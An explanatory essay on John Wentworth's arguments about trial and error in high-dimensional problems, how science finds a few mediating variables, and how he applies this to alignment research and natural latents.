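# John Wentworth on high-dimensional optimization and alignment research methods

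## Why does trial and error get harder as the number of variables grows?

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. He publishes mostly on LessWrong, an online forum for long essays about reasoning and AI, where he makes a connected argument about the limits of trial and error in two essays. "Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization" (June 2020) is about practical problems with very many variables, such as designing a bridge or planning a working day. "Science in a High-Dimensional World" (January 2021) applies the idea to experiments, where billions of things might affect the speed of a sled and the scientist's job is to find the dozen or so through which all the others act. In both essays, Wentworth advises looking inside the system instead of varying things blindly.

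Wentworth sees alignment as the same kind of search problem. He says in *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* that the central challenge is to get enough information about human values to narrow an enormous space of possible solutions down to the ones compatible with those values. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) still defends his theory-heavy research partly by arguing that brute-force iteration rarely works well unless theory has already narrowed the search.

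### Opening the box, and when it pays

In this argument, a dimension is a variable someone can change independently of the others, and a problem with n such variables is n-dimensional. Real problems have many dimensions. Wentworth estimates that even a small footbridge has thousands, counting every beam and rivet, and that a large bridge has millions if not billions.

A black-box method changes a system's inputs and observes the outputs, without using any knowledge of what is inside. A gears-level model describes the parts inside and how they affect one another. The name comes from a box of interlocking gears, where someone who knows that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions can work out which way a hidden one is turning. LessWrong's *Gears-Level* page quotes Wentworth's test for such a model, which is that looking inside the box could prove it wrong even if it had predicted all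 the outward behaviour correctly.

Wentworth's standard illustration is a maze, from *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019). Most people solve a maze by trying a path, continuing while it seems to approach the exit, and backing up at dead ends. This black-box method usually works well enough. The alternative is to study the walls first and look for a chain of them that crosses the whole maze with only one gap. Any path between points on opposite sides of the chain has to go through the gap, and the shortest path between two points on the same side never crosses the chain. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it is wasted effort for a single trip but saves time over fifty trips with different starts and ends.

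Wentworth therefore calls such a model a "capital investment": if it costs C to build and saves s each time somebody uses it, it pays for itself after C/s uses. His business example is a company that refinances car loans. It can test hundreds of combinations of advertisements and landing pages, or it can study credit records to learn what happens to people with car loans. The tests are cheaper and the company can use their results immediately, but the results become outdated when the audience or the advertising channel changes. A fact about what risky borrowers do within two years of taking a loan will probably still hold, though someone has to turn it into a better advertisement. Wentworth thinks a startup with six months of money left should run the tests, while a thousand-year-old vampire should care only about the knowledge that lasts.

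Wentworth still sees some value in black-box knowledge in the meantime. Indigenous South Americans had an elaborate way of preparing manioc, a root that contains cyanide, though they didn't know the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa but left out the steps that seemed pointless, and people there slowly fell ill. Knowing about the cyanide now makes it easy to check a new recipe or breed a safer plant, but that knowledge was very hard to get.

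In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk at a LessWrong event in July 2020, the entrepreneur who posts as mr-hire argued that gears-level models are worth building less often than LessWrong readers tend to assume. Outside one's main field and most important current problems, mr-hire considers them mostly a waste. With game theory, for instance, it is enough to know what sort of problem it applies to and what sort of solution it gives. When a problem fits, one can hire somebody who has the gears-level model, or learn only the part one needs. According to mr-hire, who admitted to playing devil's advocate, this gives 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort, though those figures are a rule of thumb and not a measurement.

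Two people in the audience disagreed. Ben Pace thought that a few core abstractions make gears much easier to acquire in each new field, which would lower C. Phil Hazelden doubted that inputs and outputs alone show whether a field will help with a given problem. Hazelden's objection is hard to answer, because the purpose of learning only a field's inputs and outputs is to recognize when the field will help.

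The points above concern the effort of building a gears-level model. "Everyday Lessons" discusses how much effort it takes to work without one, and how that effort grows with the number of variables, n.

### Guessing and climbing

The essay contains two arguments of very different strength, and it is easy to run them together.

Suppose somebody designs a bridge by generating complete designs at random, testing each one, and discarding those that don't stand. With k options for each of n variables, there are k^n possible designs. That number is manageable for a simple problem like choosing a brand of soap. But with two options per variable, 266 variables already give more designs than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80), and Wentworth's example has a hundred thousand variables. Faster testing barely helps, because a laboratory that becomes a thousand times faster can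 handle only about ten more yes-or-no variables.

Wentworth uses this arithmetic to correct a story about the evolution of the eye. In *Studies on Slack*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an eye whose parts bring no benefit until all are present, and a species that faces so little competition that it can drift through the harmful half-finished stages. Drift would eventually produce the whole eye if the stages lay along a line, but a genome can change in hundreds of thousands of places. Each stage therefore has hundreds of thousands of possible next steps, and random drift will never find the right sequence, however weak the competition. Wentworth argues that the small advantage of half an eye matters mainly because it biases the drift towards a whole one.

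A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* made a similar point about training neural networks. If a solution has 1,000 parts that do nothing until every one is in place, a search that uses only local information needs a number of steps exponential in 1,000. If the parts come in useful chunks of at most 50, the exponent drops to something like 50. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics properly, but the idea seems right. The number of steps grows exponentially with the longest stretch the search has to cross without feedback, which can be far shorter than the whole solution.

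Most real trial and error gets feedback along the way. Wentworth calls this E. coli search, after the bacterium, which finds food by moving in a random direction, continuing if things improve, and picking another direction if they don't. To estimate how much effort this wastes, he imagines a tilted plane in n dimensions. The direction of fastest improvement, called the gradient, runs straight downhill, and the n − 1 directions at right angles to it are level. Someone who takes one step along each of these n directions descends on only one of them, so about 1/n of the effort is useful. That is half in two dimensions and 0.1% in a thousand.

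In Wentworth's example, a bridge has one strut that fails under load. A designer who alters struts at random will change hundreds or thousands of sound ones before reaching it. Seeing which strut breaks first lets the designer change that one directly.

With 1,000 two-way choices, pure guessing means searching about 10^301 designs, while E. coli search on a tilted plane is about 1,000 times slower than following the gradient. That slowdown would be impractical for someone building bridges but might hardly matter for a computer running a fast simulator. "Hopeless" is a fair word for search without feedback, but the tilted plane example shows only that blind search is slow when feedback exists.

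### One part in n, or one part in √n?

A reader noticed that the bridge designer changes one strut at a time, while E. coli swims in a direction that changes all the coordinates at once. Anyone who altered a bridge that way would change the failing strut a little with every attempt.

That changes the sum. For a direction of length 1, the squares of its n components add up to 1. In a random direction the squared component along the gradient is therefore 1/n on average, and the component itself is typically about 1/√n. For n = 1,000 that comes to 0.032, so E. coli search gains roughly 3% of the distance it travels and not 0.1%. (Half of all random directions point uphill, but the search abandons those. Another reader took comfort in the fact that half of all small steps succeed in any number of dimensions. Wentworth answered that this ignores how much each success gains.)

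Changing one variable at a time gains as little as 1/n only when a single variable determines the slope, as with the strut. If the slope depends equally on all n variables, each single-variable step also gains about 1/√n.

Wentworth immediately agreed with the correction. He said he had written a few paragraphs about it but cut them because real high-dimensional problems almost never have a meaningful notion of distance. His thought experiment is to change the units by multiplying one input by 12, another by 0.01, and a third by 10^8. The system is the same, but a step of "one unit in a random direction" is now huge along some variables and negligible along others. There is no obvious common scale for comparing a change in the diameter of a rivet with a change in the position of a pier. E. coli doesn't have this problem because the energy it spends on swimming depends on distance through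 water. Wentworth suspected that the proper statement involves how unevenly the surface curves in different directions, but he hadn't tried to formalize it.

Another reader drew a distinction that is probably clearer, based on which part of the search takes the most effort. For E. coli it is the distance traveled, since sensing takes almost no effort. A bridge designer's effort goes into testing, because even a slight change requires a new bridge or at least a new simulation.

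On a curved surface, the useful length of a step is proportional to the slope along it, because a step that goes too far starts to climb again. A random direction has about 1/√n of the full slope, so its best step is about 1/√n as long as the best gradient step and gains about 1/√n as much per unit of distance. One test in a random direction therefore makes about 1/n of the progress of one gradient step. With 1,000 variables, E. coli search makes about 3% of the gradient's progress per unit of distance and 0.1% per test. Wentworth's original figure is right for bridges, even if all the variables share a common scale.

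### What mathematicians have proved

Optimization theorists have worked out bounds for methods that see only a function's value. Most of them concern convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The mathematician Yurii Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, analysed a more careful relative of E. coli search. It takes a tiny trial step in a random direction, measures the change in height, and then moves along that direction in proportion to the change. He proved that it needs at most about n times as many iterations as the ordinary gradient method. (He later published a fuller version with Vladimir Spokoiny.)

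In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied noisy problems in which the searcher can evaluate each random sample at two points. After k rounds, the remaining error is about √n times larger than it would be with gradients, where n is the number of variables. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of k, making up that factor takes n times as many rounds, not √n times as many. They also proved that no method using such pairs can do substantially better.

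Could a cleverer method avoid the factor when the measurements are exact? For smooth convex functions Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, proved that it can't. Write L for how sharply the function may bend, R for the distance within which a solution lies and ε for the error one is willing to accept. Any method, however adaptive or randomized, then needs on the order of

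n × min(n, √(LR²/ε))

evaluations on the hardest functions of this kind. The best gradient methods need about √(LR²/ε) gradients, so at moderate accuracy the factor of n is there to stay.

The other branch of the formula, n², comes from the number of coefficients in a quadratic function, which is (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 for n variables. For n = 1,000, someone who knows the function is quadratic can solve for the coefficients from 501,501 suitably chosen measurements and then go straight to the minimum. Knowing the form of the function therefore limits the number of measurements needed, whatever accuracy is required.

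These are worst-case results, and a particular problem may be easier. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Nesterov's work, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) note that the factor falls from n to about √n if the absolute values of the solution's variables have a limited sum, a condition that suits solutions with a few large entries. They also mention that random search works on language models with about a billion parameters, possibly because far fewer directions matter. But designing a bridge may be harder than these results suggest, because it is not a convex problem. A design can be better than every slight variation on it and still be much worse than a very different design, which these theorems don't guarantee the search will reach.

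### Why a gradient can cost so little

A black-box method needs about n times as much computation to estimate a gradient as to evaluate the function, which cancels the factor-of-n advantage of using gradients. The standard procedure is to evaluate the function once, then again after nudging each of the n variables separately, for n + 1 evaluations in all.

Backpropagation, the method used in training neural networks, gets the same n numbers with about as much computation as a few evaluations of the function. A program computes a function as a series of elementary operations, each using one or two earlier results. The computer runs through them once and stores every intermediate value. It then works backwards from the final result, calculating how much that result would change if each stored value changed. This backward pass handles each link between two operations once, in a few arithmetic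 steps, so the total work is a constant multiple of the work needed to evaluate the function once, whatever n is. Nesterov gives the multiple as at most four.

For example, computing the product of 1,000 numbers takes 999 multiplications. Each of its 1,000 partial derivatives is the product of the other 999 numbers, so computing them separately takes nearly a million multiplications. Computing the product and then working backwards through the same steps gives all the derivatives in about 3,000 multiplications.

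This method takes extra memory because the computer has to keep all those intermediate values. It also needs a program to go back through, which a physical bridge or a sealed simulation package doesn't provide.

Wentworth made the same comparison in the comments, and he classes backpropagation as a method that looks inside the box. Gasnikov and colleagues base their whole survey on that idea. In the 1980s, theorists proved lower limits on how many evaluations any black-box method must make, and found methods that reached those limits. Later methods that exploit the structure of the problem beat the supposedly optimal ones, both in theory and in practice. This didn't contradict the theorems, because the limits apply only to methods that don't look inside the box.

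That is strong support for Wentworth from a field with much stricter standards of proof than a forum essay. But backpropagation uses a network's internal structure automatically, so nobody needs a gears-level model of what the network is doing. Using a system's structure helps. Whether a person also has to understand that structure is a separate question, which came up in the longest dispute in the essay's comments.

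### The argument over simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is a search method modelled on the slow cooling of metal. It starts with large random changes and gradually shifts to small improvements. A reader pointed out that it works for designing computer chips, and suspected that it would now work for bridges too.

Wentworth replied that annealing is essentially E. coli search with a varying step size. It can get over a few bumps, but the overall landscape still has to be roughly bowl-shaped. If the best designs sit in deep, narrow wells surrounded by high ground, annealing is no better than brute force.

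He then narrowed his claim considerably, conceding that annealing and most other black-box methods would be reasonable choices given an accurate bridge simulator that took little compute to run. He mainly had in mind how people think and solve problems, and he called optimization by computer "a whole different game with different constraints". Someone who read only the essay would be unlikely to guess that restriction.

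Wentworth's one reservation about searching by computer was that the simulator and the definition of success have to be right for every design the search might try, and nobody can check all of those designs. Chip designers avoid this problem by first designing a chip themselves, using their understanding of its parts, and then requiring the optimizer to produce one that behaves identically and costs less.

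Wentworth's one-sentence summary of his main claim was that a human facing a complex problem has to break it into "sparsely-coupled low-dimensional subsystems", meaning parts with few variables each and few links between them. If 1,000 two-way choices fall into 100 independent groups of ten that can be tested separately, 102,400 trials cover everything, compared with about 10^301 for the undivided problem. In real problems the parts affect one another, and he thinks the interesting work lies in keeping track of how. He is happy to use trial and error within each part.

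The reader objected that somebody had to find every useful way of dividing up a problem, presumably by trying things, so the whole process may still depend on trial and error. Wentworth answered with the example of how his girlfriend had chosen a hobby. They listed what she had liked and disliked before, turned the list into requirements ("should involve producing something"), and only then looked for activities that met them, rather than sampling at random. Searching for requirements also needs guidance, but he thinks it comes from the solutions. A mathematician looking for a proof learns from failed counterexamples, and vice versa. In a maze, a chain of walls limits where the paths can go, and an open path shows where no unbroken chain can be.

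This explains how a search for structure can be less than blind, but not how difficult that search is. The k^n and 1/n figures measure the difficulty of searching without gears, and neither Wentworth nor his critic had a comparable figure for finding the structure.

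## How can a scientist find the few variables that matter?

Neither side of that dispute could say how hard it is to find structure, but seven months later Wentworth described how the search works in a laboratory. In *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, early scientists study a sled's speed without knowing any physics. The slope and the sled's weight are obvious candidates for what affects the speed, but the scientists can't rule out a curse, the phase of the moon, or foxes running through the woods.

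The scientists can't test billions of candidate variables one at a time, so they standardize what they can, using the same sled with the same weights on a smooth board at a fixed angle. After some fiddling they find that they have to hold about a dozen variables constant, and then the sled reaches the same speed every time.

The sled's speed stayed the same across all the runs, although the scientists didn't control the moon or the foxes. Whatever effect these have on sleds, they add almost nothing once the dozen variables are fixed. The scientists have therefore ruled out billions of candidate variables without listing them, even though they used a smooth board and no real hill is that smooth.

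### Why one repeatable result rules out so much

Information theory makes this precise. Call the outcome Y, the controlled variables X, and any other variable Z. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(Y;Z|X), the conditional mutual information, is the part of that remaining uncertainty that goes away when the person also learns Z. Nobody can remove more uncertainty than there is, so

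I(Y;Z|X) ≤ H(Y|X).

Suppose Y is whether the sled reaches the bottom within ten seconds, and the scientists predict it correctly 99% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is then at most

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits.

No other variable can add more than that. Z can even stand for everything else in the universe taken together, so the number of candidates doesn't matter.

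Still, 0.08 bits of information may matter. If the sled tips over in the 1% of runs that the scientists get wrong, a single neglected variable might explain every accident. Wentworth acknowledges that other variables could have a larger effect in those exceptional runs.

The same reasoning works for part of an outcome. If the scientists can predict only the first two digits of the speed, no other variables matter for those two digits, though many others may affect the third. Nobody can predict a single roll of a die, but the proportions over a few thousand rolls are predictable, and Wentworth concludes that nothing else matters much for them.

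The inequality is about prediction, not causation. A barometer can predict a storm, but moving its needle doesn't cause one. Wentworth said in the comments that he should have distinguished variables that are enough to predict an outcome from variables that are enough to produce it, but had left this out to keep the essay simple. The distinction matters less for the sled, because the scientists set the angle and the weight themselves.

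### Many influences, few direct causes

Rain affects a sled mostly by changing the surface it slides on, so someone who has measured the surface can ignore the weather report. The surface is a mediator, a variable through which other variables affect the outcome. Once the mediator is known, knowing those other variables doesn't help predict the outcome. Wentworth thinks the goal of science in a high-dimensional world is to find small sets of mediators.

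Wentworth argues that each protein in an organism interacts directly with only a few others. Biologists sometimes object that everything in a living thing affects everything else, since removing one gene measurably shifts the levels of most proteins. Wentworth accepts this, but effects can spread widely even through a sparse network. If each of 10,000 proteins acted directly on just ten others, only 0.1% of the possible links would exist, yet a disturbance could reach nearly every protein in about four steps, since 10⁴ is 10,000. To predict one protein's level, a biologist needs only the few proteins that act on it directly.

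Seeing what changes after an intervention is not enough to identify the direct causes. Researchers can now switch off genes one by one and record how the activity of all the others responds. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* points out that the usual analysis of such data captures only total effects. If switching off gene A changes gene B, the effect may have passed through a chain of other genes.

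Wentworth gives two reasons to expect small sets of mediators. First, things interact directly only with what is near them, and only a limited number of things can fit nearby. Second, influences over long distances tend to depend on simple summaries. For example, a distant star's gravitational pull depends on its total mass and hardly at all on the plasma inside.

A reader who worked in fundamental physics thought this leaves out much of the work. Even if the early scientists know the dozen variables, they can't predict the speed at a new angle until somebody discovers the laws of motion and friction. Wentworth agreed, but he considers finding the variables the harder step when there are very many candidates. Once the variables are known, trial and error is feasible, as when chemists fill in tables of reaction rates.

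Wentworth's own arithmetic about large search spaces weakens his argument here. Twelve variables with ten settings each make 10¹² combinations, far too many to list in a table, so the sled scientists would need a law or at least a good guess at its form. The physicist's counterexample was quantum gravity, where researchers roughly knew which variables a theory should involve but had still spent over fifty years looking for the theory.

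### Two experiments on yeast

Wentworth contrasts two ways of doing biology. In the first, a biologist suspects a compound makes yeast cells live longer. They grow some cultures with it and some without, measure the cell density after 24 hours, and run a statistical test. In the second, a biologist notices that some genetically identical cultures flourish while others die out, although the preparation seemed the same. They check the position of the dishes, the order of preparation, mutations, viruses and other possible causes. Eventually they find most of the variation disappears if every culture starts from cells that have divided the same number of times.

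The first experiment gives an answer about one compound. The second identifies a variable that every later experiment on such cultures has to control, and shows that the other candidate variables matter little once that one is controlled. Wentworth thinks work of the second kind has much more long-term value. He bases this on his own experience and the many papers he has read, which is limited evidence, and a LessWrong curator asked for real examples.

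The best example in the comments is the geochemist Clair Patterson, who wanted to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in a meteorite. His readings were far off because other lead was getting into the samples. He found it in his glass vials, the water, the wall paint, the solder in his desk, a colleague's lipstick, and his own hair. It took years of cleaning to bring the contamination down to a tenth of a microgram. Knowing how much lead there was everywhere later became important in the move to unleaded petrol.

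Patterson used ordinary hypothesis tests. He suspected the vials, replaced them, and measured again. Unlike the first yeast experiment, his search started from variation he couldn't explain and continued until that variation was gone. Wentworth admitted to a reader that the essay ignores the question of how to choose the next variable to test, and that nobody can simply guess and check billions of them.

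### What nobody thought to vary

The sled argument can miss variables that stay constant across the experiments. If every experiment takes place at ordinary air pressure, the scientists will get repeatable speeds without learning whether air pressure matters. The inequality doesn't help, because I(Y;Z|X) is zero when Z is constant, even if changing Z would have an enormous effect on Y.

Replication closes part of the gap, because another laboratory will differ in ways that nobody planned. Wentworth mentions, for example, that he was surprised when he checked the acidity of purified water in Los Angeles. Some conditions will be the same in every laboratory, but he argues that those are probably the same outside laboratories too. If nobody has tried a sled at a different air pressure, that is because people use sleds at atmospheric pressure, so the results will hold unless somebody takes a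 sled into space.

This defence is reasonable for sleds but weak for anything meant to work in untested conditions. A reader also noticed that it isn't enough for each variable to change at some point. Suppose an event needs both A and B, but the equipment never allows the two together. An experimenter who has tried each separately will wrongly conclude that neither has any effect. With 1,000 variables there are 499,500 pairs, and replication will cover only some of them.

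### Does a small set usually suffice?

Wentworth says that small sets of mediators generally exist, and he calls this the central empirical finding of all of science. The best evidence comes from physicists who study models with many adjustable numbers, or parameters. They call a model "sloppy" if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. Because only those few combinations noticeably affect the result, the model has a low effective dimension, however many parameters it has. Suppose several substances decay at different rates and an experimenter measures only the total amount left. If one rate is slightly higher and another slightly lower, the total hardly changes, so the experimenter can learn little about any single rate but much more about certain combinations.

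*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) shows how this comes about with particles hopping along a line. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays put or jumps to one of the six nearest places. The particles' positions depend on all seven equally after one step, but after many steps they depend mainly on how fast the particles grow in number, drift and spread out. Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of radioactive decay, magnetism and cell biology, where each successive combination of parameters matters less by a roughly constant factor. Determining the weakest combination in their comparison would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data as determining the strongest.

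Sometimes researchers can remove the unimportant combinations. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes a 29-equation, 48-parameter model of how cells respond to a growth factor. A reduced version with six equations and 12 parameters fits the same data and makes the same predictions.

Smoothness partly explains why so many models behave this way. If a prediction is a smooth curve over time, fixing it at a few moments nearly fixes it in between, which leaves the remaining parameters little to change. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, review a proof along these lines for a widely used class of smooth models. But according to *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007), fitting a flat plane to data isn't sloppy, because every direction matters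 about equally. Machta and colleagues expect the pattern when experiments observe a system's collective behaviour, but not when they measure the parameters one at a time.

All this supports Wentworth's claim that few things matter, but it fits his method less well, because the important quantities are often combinations of parameters. One of the 12 parameters in the reduced cell model combines seven of the original ones, and scientists who don't know the formula can't hold it fixed the way they could the angle of a board. There is also usually no clear line between the combinations that matter and those that don't.

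Transtrum and colleagues add that measuring the parts separately can fail, because one unknown parameter may spoil the prediction even if all the others are known precisely. It can be better to measure the whole system. For example, a scientist can find out how fast a substance spreads through water by watching it spread, without a gears-level model of the molecules. Calculating the rate from the properties of water molecules would take a lot of work.

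Human genetics looks much less favourable, because no dozen variants account for most of the heritability of height. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, studied 5.4 million people and found 12,111 separate variants associated with height. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* notes that these account for nearly all of the heritability due to common variants among Europeans.

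Even traits simpler than height can depend on thousands of genetic variants. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021) examined blood levels of testosterone, urate (a waste product that the kidneys remove) and a growth factor, using data from about 300,000 people for most analyses. Eight of the ten genes already known to be involved in urate transport lay close to a strong signal. But apart from one urate variant with a large effect, the leading pathways explained only about 10% of the measured heritability. Most of the rest came from roughly 10,000 variants per trait, scattered across the genome.

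The "omnigenic" model, which Boyle, Li and Pritchard proposed in 2017, reconciles these numbers with Wentworth's picture. A small group of core genes acts directly on a trait. The other genes active in the relevant cells, called peripheral genes, affect the trait by changing the activity of the core genes. *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* puts the ratio of active genes to core genes at 100 to 1 or more, so the tiny effects of the peripheral genes can add up to more than the core genes' own contribution. Under this model, the core genes would be mediators in Wentworth's sense.

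The agreement is partly a matter of definition, because a core gene is defined as one that acts directly. The claim that there are few core genes could be wrong. *DNA-damage-associated protein co-expression network in cardiomyocytes informs on tolerance to genetic variation* suggests that genes lie on a graded scale rather than dividing into core and periphery. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues also lacked the data to check whether the scattered variants work through the core. Even if they do, a small set of mediators helps only those who can measure them, and someone who can read only a person's DNA still needs thousands of variables.

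Readers of the essay had doubts about other fields too. One suspected that physics has accurate models because few variables matter there. Another reported on 26 statistical models from the journal *Law and Human Behavior*, of which the best explained 40% of the variance and the second best 24%. The researchers hadn't found a small set of variables that determines the outcome, possibly because they measured the wrong things.

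The essay's reviewer on LessWrong raised a different problem: most medical research tests whether a single treatment helps with a single condition. This is the same kind of test as the first yeast experiment, and it is plainly useful. *Challenges in understanding common disease* gives the example of statins, which lower blood lipids and the risk of heart disease, even though a great many genes influence both. To improve an outcome, a doctor needs only one variable with a large enough effect.

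A randomized trial also handles high dimensions, by letting chance decide who gets the drug. The thousands of other influences are then spread about evenly over the two groups, so nobody has to identify them. This seems to me the strongest objection to Wentworth's low opinion of one-off hypothesis tests.

It doesn't determine which of the countless possible drugs to test, but knowing the mediators helps researchers choose. Statins, for instance, block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol.

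When a reader pointed out that most new drugs fail in trials, Wentworth blamed companies for targeting things that merely accompany a disease. His example was amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. He saw no compelling evidence that the plaques cause memory loss, and cited a count in which only one of 244 Alzheimer's drugs tested between 2002 and 2012 succeeded. Large trials have since found that amyloid-clearing antibodies slow the disease modestly, so he was probably too dismissive of the plaques. The case also shows that it can be hard to tell whether something mediates a disease or merely accompanies it, even after decades of work.

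Wentworth later withdrew a related theoretical claim. He had argued that the information that survives over long distances in a physical system travels through deterministic constraints, which are quantities that are exactly equal in two parts of the system. He took this as near-proof that a short summary captures whatever matters far away. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed critique of that work, agreed that such summaries exist in our universe but objected that the theorems do not establish how large they are. Wentworth replied that he had been "a bit overexcited". He had assumed from physics that deterministic constraints would be low-dimensional in practice, and now thought this was arguably not true in general.

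For example, copying a computer file from machine to machine preserves millions of values exactly, and no short summary can replace them. The sled argument has the same limit. Repeatable results show that the controlled variables are enough, but a scientist can learn only from experience that there are few of them.

### Finding a faulty part without understanding it

When only a few variables matter, a black-box method can sometimes find them in far fewer tests. Suppose one of 1,000 parts is faulty. Checking them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. But if a single test can show whether a group contains the faulty part, the tester can test half the parts, keep whichever half must contain the fault, and repeat. This finds the faulty part in at most ten tests, and the tester doesn't need to know what any part does.

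When one of 1,000 successive changes breaks a program, programmers test the version from the middle of the series to learn which half contains the faulty change. One reader compared Wentworth's second yeast experiment to debugging, and Wentworth agreed that the problems are very similar. In both, the first step is to make the failure happen reliably.

Halving works well only when few parts are faulty. With ten faulty parts among 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of faulty parts, so any scheme of yes-or-no tests needs at least 78 tests in the worst case. If half the parts might be faulty, testing in groups saves almost nothing. Patterson would have had trouble with halving because his laboratory had lead in so many places that both halves of the suspected sources would have tested positive.

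The tests also have to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. Repeating each test reduces that risk. Each test must detect a faulty part no matter how many sound parts are grouped with it, and no other part can hide its effect. The fault also has to lie in a single part. If two parts cause trouble only in combination, putting them in different halves will make both halves look fine.

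Finally, the tester needs a complete list of candidate variables and a way to change half of them at once. With both, thirty tests could pick out one variable among a billion. A programmer has such a list, but the sled scientists don't, and if they had written one, they would probably have left out air pressure.

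## What did Wentworth conclude for research on agency and AI alignment?

In *MATS Models* (2022), Wentworth describes how he trained a summer's intake of alignment researchers. He starts from the fact that the number of possible theories is exponentially large and only a tiny fraction are true or useful. Finding a good one takes a lot of information, and researchers have no list of candidates to halve, so he asks where they can get that information.

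Experiments can supply plenty of information, but modelling a high-dimensional world by brute force would take exponentially many of them. Wentworth therefore thinks researchers need theory to work out where to look. His example is the invention of the transistor. Researchers noticed semiconductors behaving oddly, thought of an explanation and built a device based on it. The device didn't work quite as the theory predicted, which gave them something new to explain.

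Few people are good at both theory and experiment, so Wentworth put his trainees in teams of three. Each had a theorist, an experimentalist, and a third person who drew out the theorist's half-formed ideas by asking for examples and then wrote up the results. Participants said they found the exercises very useful, though Wentworth did not know whether the skills lasted.

### Why Wentworth wants more than a yes or no

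Testing whether a hypothesis is true gives "1 measly bit, at most" of information, in Wentworth's words, and less if the experimenter could already guess the answer.

Wentworth prefers experiments that give a new view of the whole system. His example is a matrix that records how much each output of a neural network changes when each input changes slightly. Any such matrix splits into separate channels, each carrying one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and the singular values are the strengths of these channels. If one is far larger than the rest, nearly all the influence passes through a single channel. The researcher would also see if twenty were large, and might notice a pattern that nobody had thought to test for.

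Yes/no tests can work well despite the one-bit limit, since halving a list of suspects relies on them, but the question "Is this theory right?" usually rules out far less than half. With a million equally likely theories, it gives about 0.00002 bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no. Asking better questions requires some idea of how the theories divide up. Wentworth's advice makes most sense in young fields, where researchers often don't have this. Even there, a list of a thousand singular values helps to choose between theories only if the theories predict different values.

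### From sleds to agents

Wentworth wants a theory of agents because he expects powerful AI systems to be agents. In a 2023 forum comment, he listed what such a theory would have to explain, beginning with the sled, which distant events affect only slightly or through a few mediators. Similarly, a living cell has complicated chemistry but interacts with its surroundings mostly through specific channels in its membrane. A bank's customers likewise deposit and withdraw money regardless of what happens in the back office. Wentworth calls this a boundary, and without one we couldn't say which part of the world is the agent.

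The simplest agent reaches the same outcome from many starting points by acting differently depending on what it senses. A thermostat, for example, heats a cold room and cools a hot one. Wentworth thinks more complicated agents have further features because they make the outcome more reliable or more specific, or are the easiest way to achieve it.

Modules, such as organs and company departments, have their own boundaries and exchange little information with the rest of the system. They work because problems can also be divided into parts and solved separately. For example, someone who needs milk can drive to the shop without thinking about which shelf the milk is on. A world model is something inside an agent that keeps track of the world outside. Even E. coli has one, a molecule whose concentration roughly follows how fast the sugar level changes as the bacterium swims. General-purpose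 search is the ability to make plans for almost any goal, as people do when they assemble furniture or plan an invasion.

This is a list of things to explain, and Wentworth did not show how they fit together or how understanding them would help with alignment. He has worked out one part mathematically, the conditions under which two agents with different world models must share a concept.

### Natural latents

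Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables (latents). Each latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is natural if it is also redundant, meaning that she could work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

The standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of the molecules in two regions far apart. You can work out the temperature from either region alone. Once you know the temperature, the molecules in one region carry no further information about those in the other.

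The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The exact version takes one line, using the conditional mutual information from the sled argument. Let M be a mediator and let R be a variable that can be calculated either way, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Then

H(R|M) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂)|M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|M) = 0.

The first step holds because both functions equal R, and learning R removes all uncertainty about R. The second holds because a calculation can't add information that wasn't in its inputs, and the last is the definition of a mediator. Someone who knows M therefore has no uncertainty about R. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whichever one he uses.

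No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it counts as a mediator, or he could use X₂, so Alice's latent has to be a function of each one alone.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches have the same majority result about 98% of the time. The majority result is therefore nearly redundant, and the coin's bias nearly determines it.

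Often there is no natural latent. For example, the heights of two brothers are correlated because they have the same parents, but nobody can work out the parents' genes from one brother's height. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to divide the world into those two parts, which is a lot to assume about a person and an AI that predicts much better than any person can.

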